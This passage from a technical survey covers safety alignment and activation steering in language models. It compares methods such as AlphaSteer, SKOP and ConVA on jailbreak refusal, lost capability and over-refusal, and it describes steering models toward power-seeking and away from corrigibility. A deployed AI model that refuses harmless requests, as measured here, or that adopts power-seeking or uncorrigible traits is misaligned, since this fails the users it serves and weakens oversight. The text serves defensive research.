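This predicts that adapters should protect complex abilities better than simple ones. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested the prediction on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, taking its main ability to be following instructions, and found that the adapter no longer gave a good trade-off. The collapse on IFEval in Sun and colleagues' experiments fits the prediction too. Mou and colleagues' results fit it less well. Their adapters barely changed the MT-Bench scores of Qwen and Llama, and general capability suffered somewhat more damage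 at very low ranks, where the theory predicts less. Nobody has measured the intrinsic dimension of instruction following, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters may just be easier to damage.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also tested whether making their adapters more orthogonal to the original weights would reduce the alignment tax. On the 14B model, the adapters overlapped with the original weights only slightly less than full fine-tuning did, by measures that average over directions instead of taking the largest cosine. They then removed a trained adapter's components along the 64 strongest input and output directions of each original matrix. Safety fell, so they scaled up the remainder by as much as 25%. The modified adapter did better than the plain one on AIME and GPQA, slightly better on one coding test and slightly worse on the other. Penalising the overlap during training made no reliable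 difference. If overlap with the main weight directions caused most of the tax, removing it should have helped more consistently.

### Testing for a subspace exclusive to safety

*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough challenge to the idea of a separate safety subspace. The study used five models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each had a base version and a version aligned by its developer. Subtracting the base weights from the aligned weights gives an alignment update, and the update's strongest output directions are the natural candidate for a safety subspace.

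They fine-tuned each aligned model on 20,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful answers. They then kept only the part of each update that lay inside the candidate subspace. A subspace specific to safety should carry much of the effect of the harmful training but little of the effect of the mathematical training. For comparison, they repeated the test with subspaces of the same size taken from a random matrix.

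The table shows the results with a quarter of the directions. The mathematics columns give accuracy on GSM8K, and the harm columns give an average rating from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

| Model | Maths: before → after training | Candidate quarter | Random quarter | Harm: before → after training | Candidate quarter | Random quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13% → 36% | 21% | 17% | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.05 |
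| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47% → 61% | 53% | 50% | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61% → 72% | 64% | 63% | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74% → 81% | 74% | 75% | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.40 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20% → 30% | 24% | 23% | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |

In the two smallest models, the candidate directions carried more of both effects than random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change in these directions has a large effect on behaviour, whether useful or harmful. The symmetry is weaker in the three larger models. In Llama 2 7B, the candidate quarter kept 36% of the increase in harm, compared with 10% for the random quarter, but its advantage in mathematics was one point. In Qwen2.5 7B, it had no advantage in mathematics. The alignment directions may therefore matter somewhat more for safety than for mathematics in these three models, though they are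 clearly not exclusive to safety in all five.

The same experiment undermines the assumption that low overlap means low interference, because even a small or chance-level overlap with important directions can do disproportionate damage. The candidate subspace covered a quarter of the directions and contained about a quarter of an update's squared length, as chance predicts. Random subspaces contained the same share. Yet the part of the update inside the candidate subspace often had a larger effect on behaviour.

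Ponkshe and colleagues next trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, and removed the candidate directions from the update instead of keeping them. Harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell together. Removing the candidate directions lowered accuracy faster than removing random ones, but did not reduce harmfulness more.

### Comparing updates and activations

The candidate subspace might just have been the wrong one, so Ponkshe and colleagues also compared whole updates with each other. Their measure takes the strongest directions of two matrices, k₁ and k₂ of them, and computes

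overlap = (sum of squared cosines between all pairs) / (smaller of k₁ and k₂)

The overlap is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 when one contains the other. Unlike the largest cosine, it has a simple chance level, which is the larger of the subspaces' dimensions, k₁ and k₂, divided by the dimension of the full space. For two sets of eight directions in 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.002. The chance level is much higher when the subspaces take up more of the space. For example, two planes that meet at right angles in three-dimensional space have an overlap of 0.5, which is below the chance level of 0.67.

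If safety had its own subspace, alignment and harmful training should both act on it, in opposite directions. All pairs of updates overlapped more than they would by chance, but those from mathematical and harmful training overlapped most. This may be partly because both runs started from the same aligned model and used the same settings, while the developer's alignment was a much larger process.

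In a second, stronger version of the test, Ponkshe and colleagues made their own safety-tuned models by training the base versions on safe answers from BeaverTails, the dataset that also supplied the harmful answers. The safety update overlapped most with the mathematical update, although the shared source should have made it more like the harmful one. The overall conclusions also held in a small Llama model that they safety-tuned with DPO.

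To compare activations, they ran 5,000 mathematics problems and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts through the models and applied the same measure in each layer. The activations from the two harmful sets didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with those from the mathematics problems.

This last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the measure starts with the directions in which activations are largest. Suppose harmful prompts give activations of (10, 1) and (−10, 1), and ordinary prompts give (10, −1) and (−10, −1). Both sets have the same strongest direction, (1, 0), so their overlap is 1. Their full subspaces are also identical. But the second entry is positive for every harmful prompt and negative for every ordinary one, so a developer could use it for steering.

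### What a shared subspace still allows

Ponkshe and colleagues say that their findings are compatible with successful steering. A direction can reliably control refusal in one model, at one layer, without belonging to a stable subspace that encodes only safety. They challenge the stronger assumption that such a subspace exists, on which several defences rely. *SaLoRA* (2025), for example, assumes that the most important safety features lie in a low-rank subspace. It estimates this subspace from unsafe prompts with safe answers, and keeps the features that a new adapter adds orthogonal to it. If the protected directions also serve general learning, this kind of defence should make new skills harder to learn. Ponkshe and colleagues didn't test SaLoRA's own subspace, so the size of any such effect remains unknown.

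Developers can reduce the alignment tax without finding a subspace that affects only safety. If a direction makes a model both safer and clearer in its explanations, using it doesn't reduce general ability. A direction that harms mathematics can also be useful if enough of it remains after a developer removes the harmful part. NSPO and OGPSA rely on this removal, so they don't need to find a separate safety subspace.

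The experiments also measured how well models learned new mathematics, which is different from keeping existing abilities. The results on existing knowledge are more encouraging. For the mixed training data, Ponkshe and colleagues checked MMLU in the 1.5B and 3B Qwen models at every projection setting. Scores stayed at about 61–62% and 64–65%, respectively, while harmfulness varied, so safety could worsen in these models with little effect on general knowledge. The claim that an adapter can improve safety with as little effect still rests on the benchmark results, which depend on the training recipe.

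## Steering designed to leave ordinary inputs alone

A fixed steering vector shifts harmless prompts as far as harmful ones. Newer methods either make the added vector depend on the prompt or remove the part of a fixed vector that does the most damage.

### AlphaSteer's prompt-dependent vector

AlphaSteer replaces the fixed vector with a matrix Δ that multiplies the current activation h:

new activation = h + λΔh

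Here λ is the steering strength. Sheng and colleagues want Δh to be close to zero on harmless prompts and close to a refusal vector r on harmful ones. They build Δ separately for each steered layer:

1. Run about 14,000 harmless prompts through the model and record the activation at each prompt's last token. Most of the prompts are everyday instructions from a dataset called Alpaca, and 900 are mathematics problems.
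2. Find the directions that these activations use least, with the same eigenvalue calculation as NSPO, and form the matrix P that projects onto them.
3. Compute r as the mean activation on harmful prompts that the model refused minus the mean on harmful prompts that it answered.
4. Record the activations H for 2,000 harmful prompts, and find the matrix M that minimises ‖MPH − R‖² + α‖MP‖², where every column of R is r. The second term discourages large entries. Then Δ = MP.

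The last step has an exact solution, so AlphaSteer needs no gradient training. On Llama 3.1 8B, the whole procedure took 90 seconds.

Suppose the sampled harmless prompts have activations (2, 0) and (3, 0), so P keeps only the second entry. A harmful prompt has activation (2, 1), and the refusal vector r is (−1, 2). If Δ has rows (0, −1) and (0, 2), it maps (2, 1) to r and (3, 0) to (0, 0). A harmless prompt that differs slightly from the sample, with activation (2, 0.2), gets (−0.2, 0.4), which is a fifth of r. AlphaSteer has no threshold for switching steering on, so an unusual but harmless prompt gets a partial push towards refusal.

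As in NSPO, the null space is approximate. Sheng and colleagues include the least-used 60% of directions in it. In Llama 3.1 8B, this protects about 1,640 of 4,096 directions and leaves the rest open to steering. The protected directions contain 96% to 99% of the squared length of activations from harmless test prompts.

Δ also can't separate prompts at opposite ends of one direction, because it has no constant term. Suppose ordinary prompts give (10, −1) and (−10, −1), and harmful ones give (10, 1) and (−10, 1). P would keep the second entry, and a Δ that added r to harmful prompts would add −r to ordinary ones. Like NSPO, AlphaSteer therefore needs harmful prompts to use directions that ordinary prompts barely use.

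### Defence and ability in AlphaSteer's own tests

Sheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models against seven kinds of jailbreak attack that weren't in the training data. The table compares AlphaSteer with adding r to every prompt. The XSTest score is the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model answered. AlpacaEval compares the model's answers with those of a reference model.

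| Model and steering | Jailbreaks refused | XSTest | AlpacaEval | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 49% | 92.4 | 50.0 | 45 | 81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed vector | 100% | 4.0 | 10.4 | 37 | 65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaSteer | 93% | 91.2 | 48.1 | 46 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, none | 21% | 97.2 | 50.0 | 67 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fixed vector | 100% | 71.6 | 4.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AlphaSteer | 97% | 95.6 | 48.1 | 65 | 95 |
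| Gemma 2 9B, none | 25% | 82.0 | 50.0 | 44 | 79 |
| Gemma 2 9B, fixed vector | 99% | 6.0 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, AlphaSteer | 98% | 79.2 | 48.5 | 43 | 79 |

AlphaSteer kept most of the fixed vector's protection, and no AlpacaEval or mathematics score fell by more than 2 points. Each mathematics test had only 100 questions, so changes of a few points could be due to chance. Fine-tuning Llama on refusals, with the same amount of data, gave less protection and reduced ability more. It raised the share of jailbreaks refused to 69% and cut the MATH score from 45 to 27.

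AlphaSteer's ability scores stayed roughly level as the steering strength rose, while competing steering methods kept theirs only at low strengths. AlphaSteer needed nearly its full strength to counter some attacks. On three variants of one attack, Llama refused 0% of prompts without steering, 0% to 15% at a strength of 0.4, and 84% to 100% at the default of 0.5.

The share of directions open to steering matters more for ability. Sheng and colleagues varied it on Llama:

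| Directions open to steering | Jailbreaks refused | XSTest | GSM8K | Average of the four utility tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 92.8 | 81 | 67.4 |
| 30% | 92% | 92.4 | 80 | 67.3 |
| 60% | 93% | 91.2 | 84 | 67.3 |
| 90% | 98% | 88.4 | 78 | 63.4 |
| 99% | 99% | 78.0 | 33 | 42.1 |

Between 30% and 60%, the choice hardly matters. Opening almost every direction brings back much of the fixed vector's damage.

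Sheng and colleagues also tested whether the protection extends to subjects missing from the reference data. When they removed all the mathematics from this sample of harmless prompts, the mathematics scores of Llama and Gemma barely changed, but Qwen's GSM8K score fell by 4 points. The effect may have been small because the protected directions still held 92% of the squared length of activations on mathematics prompts, down from 97%. The size of the sample mattered much more. With 3,000 harmless prompts instead of 14,000, Llama's average score fell from 67.3 to 52.9. NSPO worked with about 1,000 texts, perhaps because it records a vector for every token, while AlphaSteer records one per prompt.

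### PatchBench's test of collateral damage

An independent test found larger losses. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) examined how steering affects prompts that resemble the ones it is meant to fix. For each model, they collected 50 harmful requests that the model had answered, then had another language model write 29 variations of each. Nineteen variations keep the harmful aim, five keep the form of the request but make its aim harmless, and five reuse its alarming words in a harmless question.

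The table gives results before and after AlphaSteer. Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters, is by far the largest model in the study.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless variations answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40% → 93% | 99% → 94% | 66.5 → 61.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 32% → 73% | 99% → 96% | 62.0 → 51.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% → 88% | 97% → 74% | 68.3 → 65.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18% → 66% | 99% → 95% | 58.4 → 48.2 |
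| Llama 4 Scout | 18% → 80% | 99% → 75% | – |

A 10-point loss on MMLU is hard to reconcile with the claim that AlphaSteer doesn't compromise general ability. The reference data may explain part of the loss. Canesse and colleagues took their harmless prompts from Alpaca and Coconot, a dataset about when a model should decline a request. These look quite different from their MMLU prompts, which each show five solved multiple-choice questions before the one to answer. The choice of settings probably contributed too, because they picked the ones that best separated harmful from harmless requests, without penalising lost knowledge. Some of the loss may also be due to over-refusal.

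Llama 3.1 8B is the only model in both studies. It had the smallest loss on MMLU but refused about a quarter of the harmless variations, although Sheng and colleagues had found almost no over-refusal on XSTest. The two results are compatible because XSTest checks whether alarming words trigger refusals, and in PatchBench those words caused few wrong refusals on Llama. Most of its wrong refusals were of harmless requests with the same form as a harmful one.

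PatchBench also compares AlphaSteer with other ways of steering towards refusal. Conditional steering adds a fixed vector only when a prompt passes a test for harmfulness, and AdaSteer adjusts the strengths of two vectors for each prompt. These are averages over the four smaller models:

| Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless variations answered | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30% | 98% | – |
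| Fixed vector | 90% | 52% | −16.5 points |
| Conditional steering | 73% | 80% | −1.3 points |
| AdaSteer | 85% | 83% | −6.0 points |
| AlphaSteer | 80% | 90% | −7.0 points |

AlphaSteer was the best of the four at answering harmless variations, but conditional steering preserved much more knowledge. On Llama, conditional steering lowered MMLU by less than 0.1 points but reduced the share of harmless variations answered by 26 points. A developer who measured only one of these would misjudge the side effects.

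Conditional steering did far worse in Sheng and colleagues' experiments, where all three models scored zero on both mathematics tests because the rule misclassified mathematics questions as harmful requests. The same method can therefore look as if it barely affects general ability or severely damages it, depending on how the researchers set its threshold. This is a reason to be cautious about results that show one method outperforming its competitors.

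### How steering diverts attention

SKOP, a method from May 2026, is designed to keep the model attending to the right parts of the prompt, which is a narrower goal than protecting the whole activation.

Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Each head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for every token so far. The inner product of the query and a key gives that token's score, and the head converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. Adding λr to the query changes the gap between the scores of tokens a and b by

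λ⟨r, kₐ − k_b⟩ / √d

where kₐ and k_b are the tokens' keys and d is the number of entries in a key. Raising every score by the same amount has no effect on the shares, so only the differences between keys matter.

Suppose a prompt contains a price, whose key is (2, 1), and a filler word, whose key is (0, 1). Ignoring the √d scaling, a query of (1, 0) gives them scores of 2 and 0, so the price gets 88% of the attention. Steering by (−1, 1) changes the query to (0, 1). Both scores become 1, and the price's share drops to 50%. The keys differ by (2, 0), and removing the steering vector's component in that direction leaves (0, 1). Steering by this vector instead changes the query to (1, 1), so the scores are 3 and 1 and the price gets 88% again. This vector can still shift attention between tokens whose keys differ in the second entry.

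In *Don't Lose Focus*, SKOP's developers applied this idea to steering vectors that act on queries. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Run ordinary tasks through the model without steering. For each head, find the smallest set of tokens that together receive 80% of the attention, and call these the focus tokens. In prompts averaging about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 usually qualify.
2. Compute the differences between the keys of focus tokens and the keys of all other tokens. Find the main directions of these differences, enough to account for 90% of their total squared length, and remove those directions from the steering vector.
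3. Use the projected vector only in the 20% of heads where the original would disturb attention most. The other heads get the original vector.

The developers also tried a stricter constraint, adapted from AlphaSteer, which removes the main directions in which any keys differ. Removing the directions that account for just 20% of the variation in the keys eliminated most of the steering effect. Query steering works only by changing attention, so a constraint that prevents all changes to attention also prevents the steering.

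### SKOP's trade-off

The developers steered Llama 3.1 8B and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model towards truthfulness and three other behaviours, including power-seeking. Power-seeking is undesirable in an assistant but useful for testing whether steering can change a model's apparent goals. A language model rated the degree of power-seeking on a scale from 1 to 4. Each ability score is an average over all four steering targets.

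| Llama 3.1 8B | Power-seeking | Truthfulness | IFBench (instructions) | ARC (science) | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.83 | 46.1 | 26.2 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 75.2 |
| Query steering | 2.55 | 66.1 | 11.5 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 22.5 |
| SKOP | 2.51 | 65.9 | 25.0 | 65.0 | 65.2 | 66.6 |

SKOP kept nearly all of the steering effect and reduced the average loss of ability from 33 points to 4, and from 32 to 7 on Gemma. The developers chose each method's strength for its effect on the target behaviour, without regard to ability, so plain query steering probably doesn't have to reduce ability as much as it did here.

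The protection was weakest in mathematics. GSM8K scores still fell by 9 points on Llama and 13 on Gemma, even though a quarter of the 4,000 reference examples came from GSM8K. The rest were general instructions, reading comprehension and questions about everyday physics. Some of the protection carries over to tasks outside the reference data, such as ARC, HellaSwag and IFBench.

Another test steered Llama for truthfulness and varied the source of the reference data. Average ability was 59.6 without steering and 26.6 with plain query steering. SKOP raised it to 55.5 with the mixed data, 52.4 with instructions alone, 51.1 with mathematics alone and 42.7 with reading comprehension alone, so even a poorly matched sample prevented about half of the loss.

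There is good evidence that the removed directions cause much of the damage. On the most affected heads, the part of the vector that SKOP keeps produced 88% of the full vector's gain in truthfulness but only 21% of its loss of ability. Shortening the original vector to the same length without projecting it gave an average score of 36.4 on HellaSwag and GSM8K, compared with 62.6 for SKOP, so weaker steering alone doesn't explain the benefit.

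The developers also counted errors like the one about the pizza price, in which the model wrongly claims that the prompt lacks necessary information. When they steered Llama towards power-seeking on 100 mathematics problems, this error appeared in 11 answers without SKOP and in one with it.

Longer prompts make the problem worse. In one test, the model had to retrieve a fact from 16,000 tokens of text while steering pushed it to put its answer in quotation marks. Accuracy was 98% without steering, 73% with plain query steering and 88% with SKOP.

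SKOP works only for steering that acts on queries. A standard steering vector is added to the whole activation, so it also changes the keys and the information each token passes on. Projecting the query doesn't undo those effects.

### Removing one direction that carries the safety cost

Some methods repair a finished steering vector by projecting out the component that causes unwanted side effects. It is difficult to find a direction that accounts for most of these side effects but little of the intended effect.

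A steering vector meant to change something unrelated to safety can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (ICML 2026) searches for a change to the vector that restores refusals of harmful requests under two constraints. The vector must keep its intended effect, and refusals of harmless requests must stay below a limit. The search uses primal-dual updates, which put more weight on a constraint whenever the current solution violates it.

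The search produces a single direction. According to *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible*, removing this direction from the steering vector greatly reduces the loss of safety across several models and steering targets, including under types of attack not used in the search. The vector keeps its original effect, and the model refuses harmless requests about as often as before.

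The repaired vector is orthogonal to a direction that damages safety, not to a sample of ordinary tasks. Neither constraint covers mathematics or knowledge, so the method doesn't guarantee a low alignment tax. A developer could add a limit on lost ability in the same way, then use the search to see whether one direction also accounts for most of that loss.

### Removing the steepest directions

Azizi and colleagues choose which directions to remove from the steering vector by the curvature of an error for the target behaviour. This error is the negative log probability that the answer starts with a suitable word, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. They estimate how sharply the error curves as the steering vector changes, averaging over 12 prompts. They then subtract the vector's components along the 15 directions with the greatest curvature, which are the "sharp" directions described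 earlier. Finding these directions takes about 40 seconds per layer.

If a fraction ε of the steering vector's squared length lies along the sharp directions, removing that part gives a new vector whose cosine with the original is √(1 − ε). In the experiments ε was between 1% and 5%, so the cosine was at least 0.974. Fifteen random directions would account for about 0.4% of the squared length, so standard steering vectors point along the sharp directions more than chance would predict.

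This small subtraction barely changes the vector's effect on the first word of an answer, but it matters more over a whole answer. Azizi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on open-ended answers of 80 to 150 tokens, and the cleaned vector produced the intended behaviour better than the original in all 25 conditions. They also found that the sharp part accounted for a disproportionate share of the difference between the steered and unsteered models' next-token probabilities, so removing it might reduce side effects too.

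That remains a guess, because these results measure the target behaviour and not general ability. The 12 prompts also come from the task being steered. If that task is sentiment, the cleaned vector avoids directions in which the error on sentiment curves sharply, but the error on mathematics could curve sharply in other directions.

### Rotating activations within a plane

In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) rotate activations instead of adding to them. They choose a plane that contains the direction for a behaviour such as refusal, then rotate the part of each activation in that plane to a chosen angle. For example, if the plane covers the first two entries, the activation (3, 4, 7) has an in-plane part of (3, 4), with length 5. Rotating that part onto the positive first axis gives (5, 0, 7), and rotating it to the opposite direction gives (−5, 0, 7).

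Rotation leaves the third entry and the activation's length unchanged, so it avoids the abnormally long activations that a large steering vector can produce. It also gives finer control. As Vu and Nguyen increased the angle, Qwen2.5 7B went from refusing a harmful request to answering evasively, then complying, then redirecting the user to something harmless.

The method changes activations only within the plane, but it doesn't ensure that the plane is orthogonal to the directions that support general capability. Vu and Nguyen estimated the refusal direction from 416 harmful requests and 512 Alpaca instructions. If the plane also carries information about a maths problem, rotating every activation to the same angle erases some of that information. An adaptive version reduces this risk by rotating only activations that already point towards the behaviour.

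Vu and Nguyen tested general ability on shortened versions of six benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag, which differ considerably from the Alpaca instructions. They report minimal losses across several families of models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. But each benchmark had only 100 questions, so a real loss of 5 points on one of them could easily go unnoticed.

*Don't Lose Focus* tested the adaptive version and found a clear tax. Average ability fell from 59.6 to 49.7 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 57.0 to 45.8 on Gemma, while truthfulness rose by 11 points on Llama but by less than 1 on Gemma. These tests steered for truthfulness and apparent goals instead of refusal, and used whichever angle had the strongest effect on the target, so a smaller rotation might have reduced ability less.

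## Steering several values at once

A developer usually wants a model to express more than one value, and steering towards one can disturb the others. Much of the research on this problem takes its list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory names ten that people in many cultures recognise. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, in which neighbours tend to go together and values on opposite sides, such as security and stimulation, tend to conflict. The values form four groups. Conservation (security, conformity and tradition) is opposite openness to change (self-direction and stimulation), and self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism) is opposite self-enhancement (achievement and power). Hedonism belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement.

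### Steering no harder than necessary

*Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces ConVA, which steers a model towards any one of the ten values. Like other steering methods, it learns a direction from contrasting pairs of texts. When Jin and colleagues asked GPT-4o for texts about security, words such as "digital" and "financial" appeared often in the positive examples and rarely in the negative ones, so a direction learned from those texts would partly encode computers and money. They therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each positive text so that the character acts on the opposite value while the scene and sentence structure stay as similar as possible. About 100 pairs are enough to learn the direction for each value.

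ConVA then trains a simple classifier on the activations in each layer:

probability that activation e expresses the value = sigmoid(w·e + b)

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability, and training sets w and b. The value vector v is w scaled to length 1. To steer an activation, ConVA adds εv, where ε is the smallest amount that brings the probability up to a chosen threshold P₀:

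ε = (sigmoid⁻¹(P₀) − w·e − b) / ‖w‖

Suppose w is (3, 4), b is 0 and the threshold is 90%, which corresponds to a score of about 2.2. The activation (1, −1) has a score of −1, so ε is 3.2 / 5 = 0.64. The activation (2, 1) already scores 10, so ConVA does not change it.

ConVA also has a gate, a separate classifier that estimates whether the prompt relates to human values. If the gate's score is too low, ConVA doesn't steer. Otherwise, it edits every token in each layer where the value classifier is more than 90% accurate, except the last five layers, where steering made the text less fluent.

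On Llama 2 7B Chat, Jin and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 29.6% in control success, the share of answers that put the chosen value first. For every value, at least 97% of answers were fluent. Three human raters judged that ConVA succeeded in 79% to 87% of cases. For simpler methods, the figures were 47% to 52% (contrastive activation addition) and 30% to 43% (a role-play prompt). Power was one of the harder values to steer towards.

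The same model scored 0.476 on four MMLU subjects without steering, 0.455 with ConVA and 0.272 with ConVA but no gate. Without the gate, it did barely better than guessing, even though each edit was the smallest that would satisfy the classifier. The gate prevented about nine-tenths of the loss, but the remaining 2-point drop doesn't quite fit the paper's claim that ConVA works without hurting performance.

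ConVA limits the damage by steering less often and less strongly. It doesn't make the value vector orthogonal to anything. Jin and colleagues chose the four subjects because they considered them unrelated to the ten values (one of them is business ethics), so the result mostly shows that the gate usually stays closed on such questions. A request for help with a difficult family decision that involves arithmetic would probably open the gate, and nothing would then prevent the steering from affecting the arithmetic.

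### Why values interfere

Jin and colleagues left steering several values at once to future work, after early attempts suggested that existing methods would do poorly. In layer 15 of Llama 2 7B Chat, their vectors for values from the same Schwartz group tend to have similar directions, but so do their vectors for some values that ought to conflict, such as security and self-direction. This is one obstacle to steering several values at once, because pushing the model towards one of these conflicting values would also push it towards the other.

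Suppose the vector for honesty is (1, 0) and the vector for caution is (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and their cosine is 0.6. Adding the honesty vector alone moves the activation 1 unit along honesty and 0.6 units along caution. Adding both vectors moves it by (1.6, 0.8), which is 1.6 units along each, or 60% more than the developer intended.

The usual remedy is to orthogonalise one vector against the other. Removing the honesty component from the caution vector leaves (0, 0.8). Adding this no longer changes honesty, but the projection has removed 0.6² = 36% of the caution vector's squared length. The honesty vector still moves caution by 0.6, because nothing has changed that vector. Starting from the other side gives a different answer:

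| Vectors added | Movement along honesty | Movement along caution |
|---|---|---|
| Both original vectors | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Original honesty, orthogonalised caution | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| Orthogonalised honesty, original caution | 1.24 | 1.00 |

The developer therefore has to decide which value gets exactly the requested push. With ten values there are more than three million possible orders.

Some researchers add the vectors without correction. *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) finds the attention heads whose activations best distinguish good from bad examples of six qualities, including harmlessness, honesty and helpfulness. It then adds a weighted sum of the qualities' directions in those heads. Its theory assumes that few heads serve more than one value and that the directions within shared heads rarely conflict.

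On Qwen3-8B, steering towards all six values at once raised five on both test sets, but harmlessness fell from 66% to 60% on one set and from 70% to 66% on the other. Ma and colleagues attribute this to trade-offs between values. That may not be the whole explanation, because steering the same model towards harmlessness alone also failed to help (58% before and 57% after, on a set of jailbreak requests), and correcting for overlap between vectors can't fix that failure.

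### Choosing all the strengths together

Orthogonalising vectors one after another isn't the only option. A developer can instead work out how much of each original vector to add so that every value moves by the requested amount. To move 1 unit along honesty and none along caution in the example, the strengths a and b must satisfy

a + 0.6b = 1 and 0.6a + b = 0

The solution is a = 1.5625 and b = −0.9375, which gives the vector (1, −0.75). Its inner product is 1 with the honesty vector and 0 with the caution vector. The order of the values no longer matters. In general, if G is the matrix of inner products between the vectors and w lists the requested movements, the strengths are G⁻¹w.

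The corrected vector has length 1.25, and its length increases with the overlap. For two vectors with a cosine of ρ, it is 1/√(1 − ρ²), or about 2 when ρ is 0.87. If the loss of general capability grows with the square of the steering strength, as Wolf and colleagues predict, separating two values that overlap this much could quadruple the loss. Keeping the vector at its original length avoids the extra loss but halves the intended effect.

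In September 2026, Pan, Barron and colleagues tested this correction in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*. They steered answers to questions about climate change towards factual accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, or duties to future generations. To build each vector, they subtracted the model's activations under a neutral prompt from its activations under a prompt describing a person who holds the value. On Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, the cosines between these vectors ranged from 0.54 to 0.87. Most of the overlap came from one shared component, which they interpret as a general tendency to be opinionated.

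For each question, a language model compared the steered answer with the unsteered one and judged which put more emphasis on a given value. A score of 50% means that steering made no difference on average. Pan and colleagues subtract the average score for the other values from the score for the target value, and call the result the net steering effect:

| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Target value | Other values | Net steering effect |
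|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9 points |
| Corrected strengths | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0 points |

The correction more than doubled the net effect, but most of the gain came from a fall in the other values' score, from almost exactly 50% to 42.9%. The corrected answers therefore put less emphasis on those values than the unsteered model did. That may suit someone who wants an answer focused on social justice, but a developer who wants the other values unchanged would be worse off, at least on average. Some of the fall may be unavoidable, since answers were limited to 256 tokens and saying more about one value leaves less room for the rest.

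The improvement was smaller on larger models. With the same kind of vector, the net effect rose from 1.0 to 3.4 points on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and by 4.7 points on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. Instructing the 3B model to emphasise the target value gave a net effect of 16.9 points, not significantly different from the corrected vector's 14.0. Combining the instruction with the vector gave 27.7 points, so steering can add to the effect of a prompt.

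### Directions that detect and directions that control

Pan and colleagues also trained classifiers to detect which values a question involves. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the classifiers' directions were almost orthogonal to the steering vectors for the same values, with cosines between 0.01 and 0.09. Two random directions in this model would typically have a cosine of about 0.01.

This matters for any method that tries to remove a behaviour by projecting out the direction that detects it. If the cosine between the detector and the steering vector is 0.09, the projection removes 0.09², or less than 1%, of the steering vector's squared length. The detector's output would then stay the same, while the model's behaviour might change almost as much as before. The same could happen with general capability, because a direction that a classifier uses to detect mathematics in a prompt isn't necessarily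 one that the model uses to solve the problem.

Pan and colleagues exaggerate when they call the detecting directions "causally inert". Steering Llama 3.2 3B Instruct along them had a net effect of 5.8 points, almost the same as simply adding the ordinary steering vectors. ConVA's vectors, which also come from classifiers, control Llama 2 7B Chat well.

The difference is probably due to what each classifier learned to distinguish. Pan and colleagues' classifiers separate questions that involve social justice from questions that don't, so they can work by recognising the topic. ConVA's classifiers separate texts in which a character acts on a value from texts about the same scene in which the character acts against it. Directions learned from this comparison seem more likely to influence the model's choices. Researchers therefore need to steer along each detector's direction and measure the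 result to find out whether it also controls behaviour.

### Setting a trait's level

In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (October 2026), Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues combine orthogonalisation with a different way of applying the vectors. They move each activation to a chosen position along the steering vector instead of adding a fixed amount. If the vector is (1, 0) and the chosen position is 3, the activations (1, 4) and (5, 4) both become (3, 4).

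When the steering vectors for two traits overlap, setting the level of the second trait changes the level of the first. Ogasawara and colleagues avoid this by writing the activation as a sum of multiples of the steering vectors plus a remainder, then changing only the multiples. With the earlier honesty and caution vectors, the activation (2, 1) is 1.25 times honesty plus 1.25 times caution. Setting honesty's multiple to 0 leaves (0.75, 1), which is still 1.25 times caution. The developer can set the two multiples in either order and get the same result.

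The traits are orthogonal in these new coordinates, but the activation still moves along the original honesty vector, which overlaps with the caution vector. The activation's inner product with the caution vector therefore falls from 2 to 1.25. If later layers use this inner product to measure caution, the measured value will change even though caution's multiple has stayed the same. This may be one reason the method reduced interference without eliminating it.

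Most of the experiments used Llama 2 7B Chat and traits such as power-seeking, corrigibility and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. Ogasawara and colleagues measured how much the score for one trait varied as they changed the strength of another. These are the averages for pairs of traits whose vectors overlapped strongly, with cosines from 0.62 to 0.87:

| Method | Variation caused by the other trait |
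|---|---|
| Plain addition | 1.508 |
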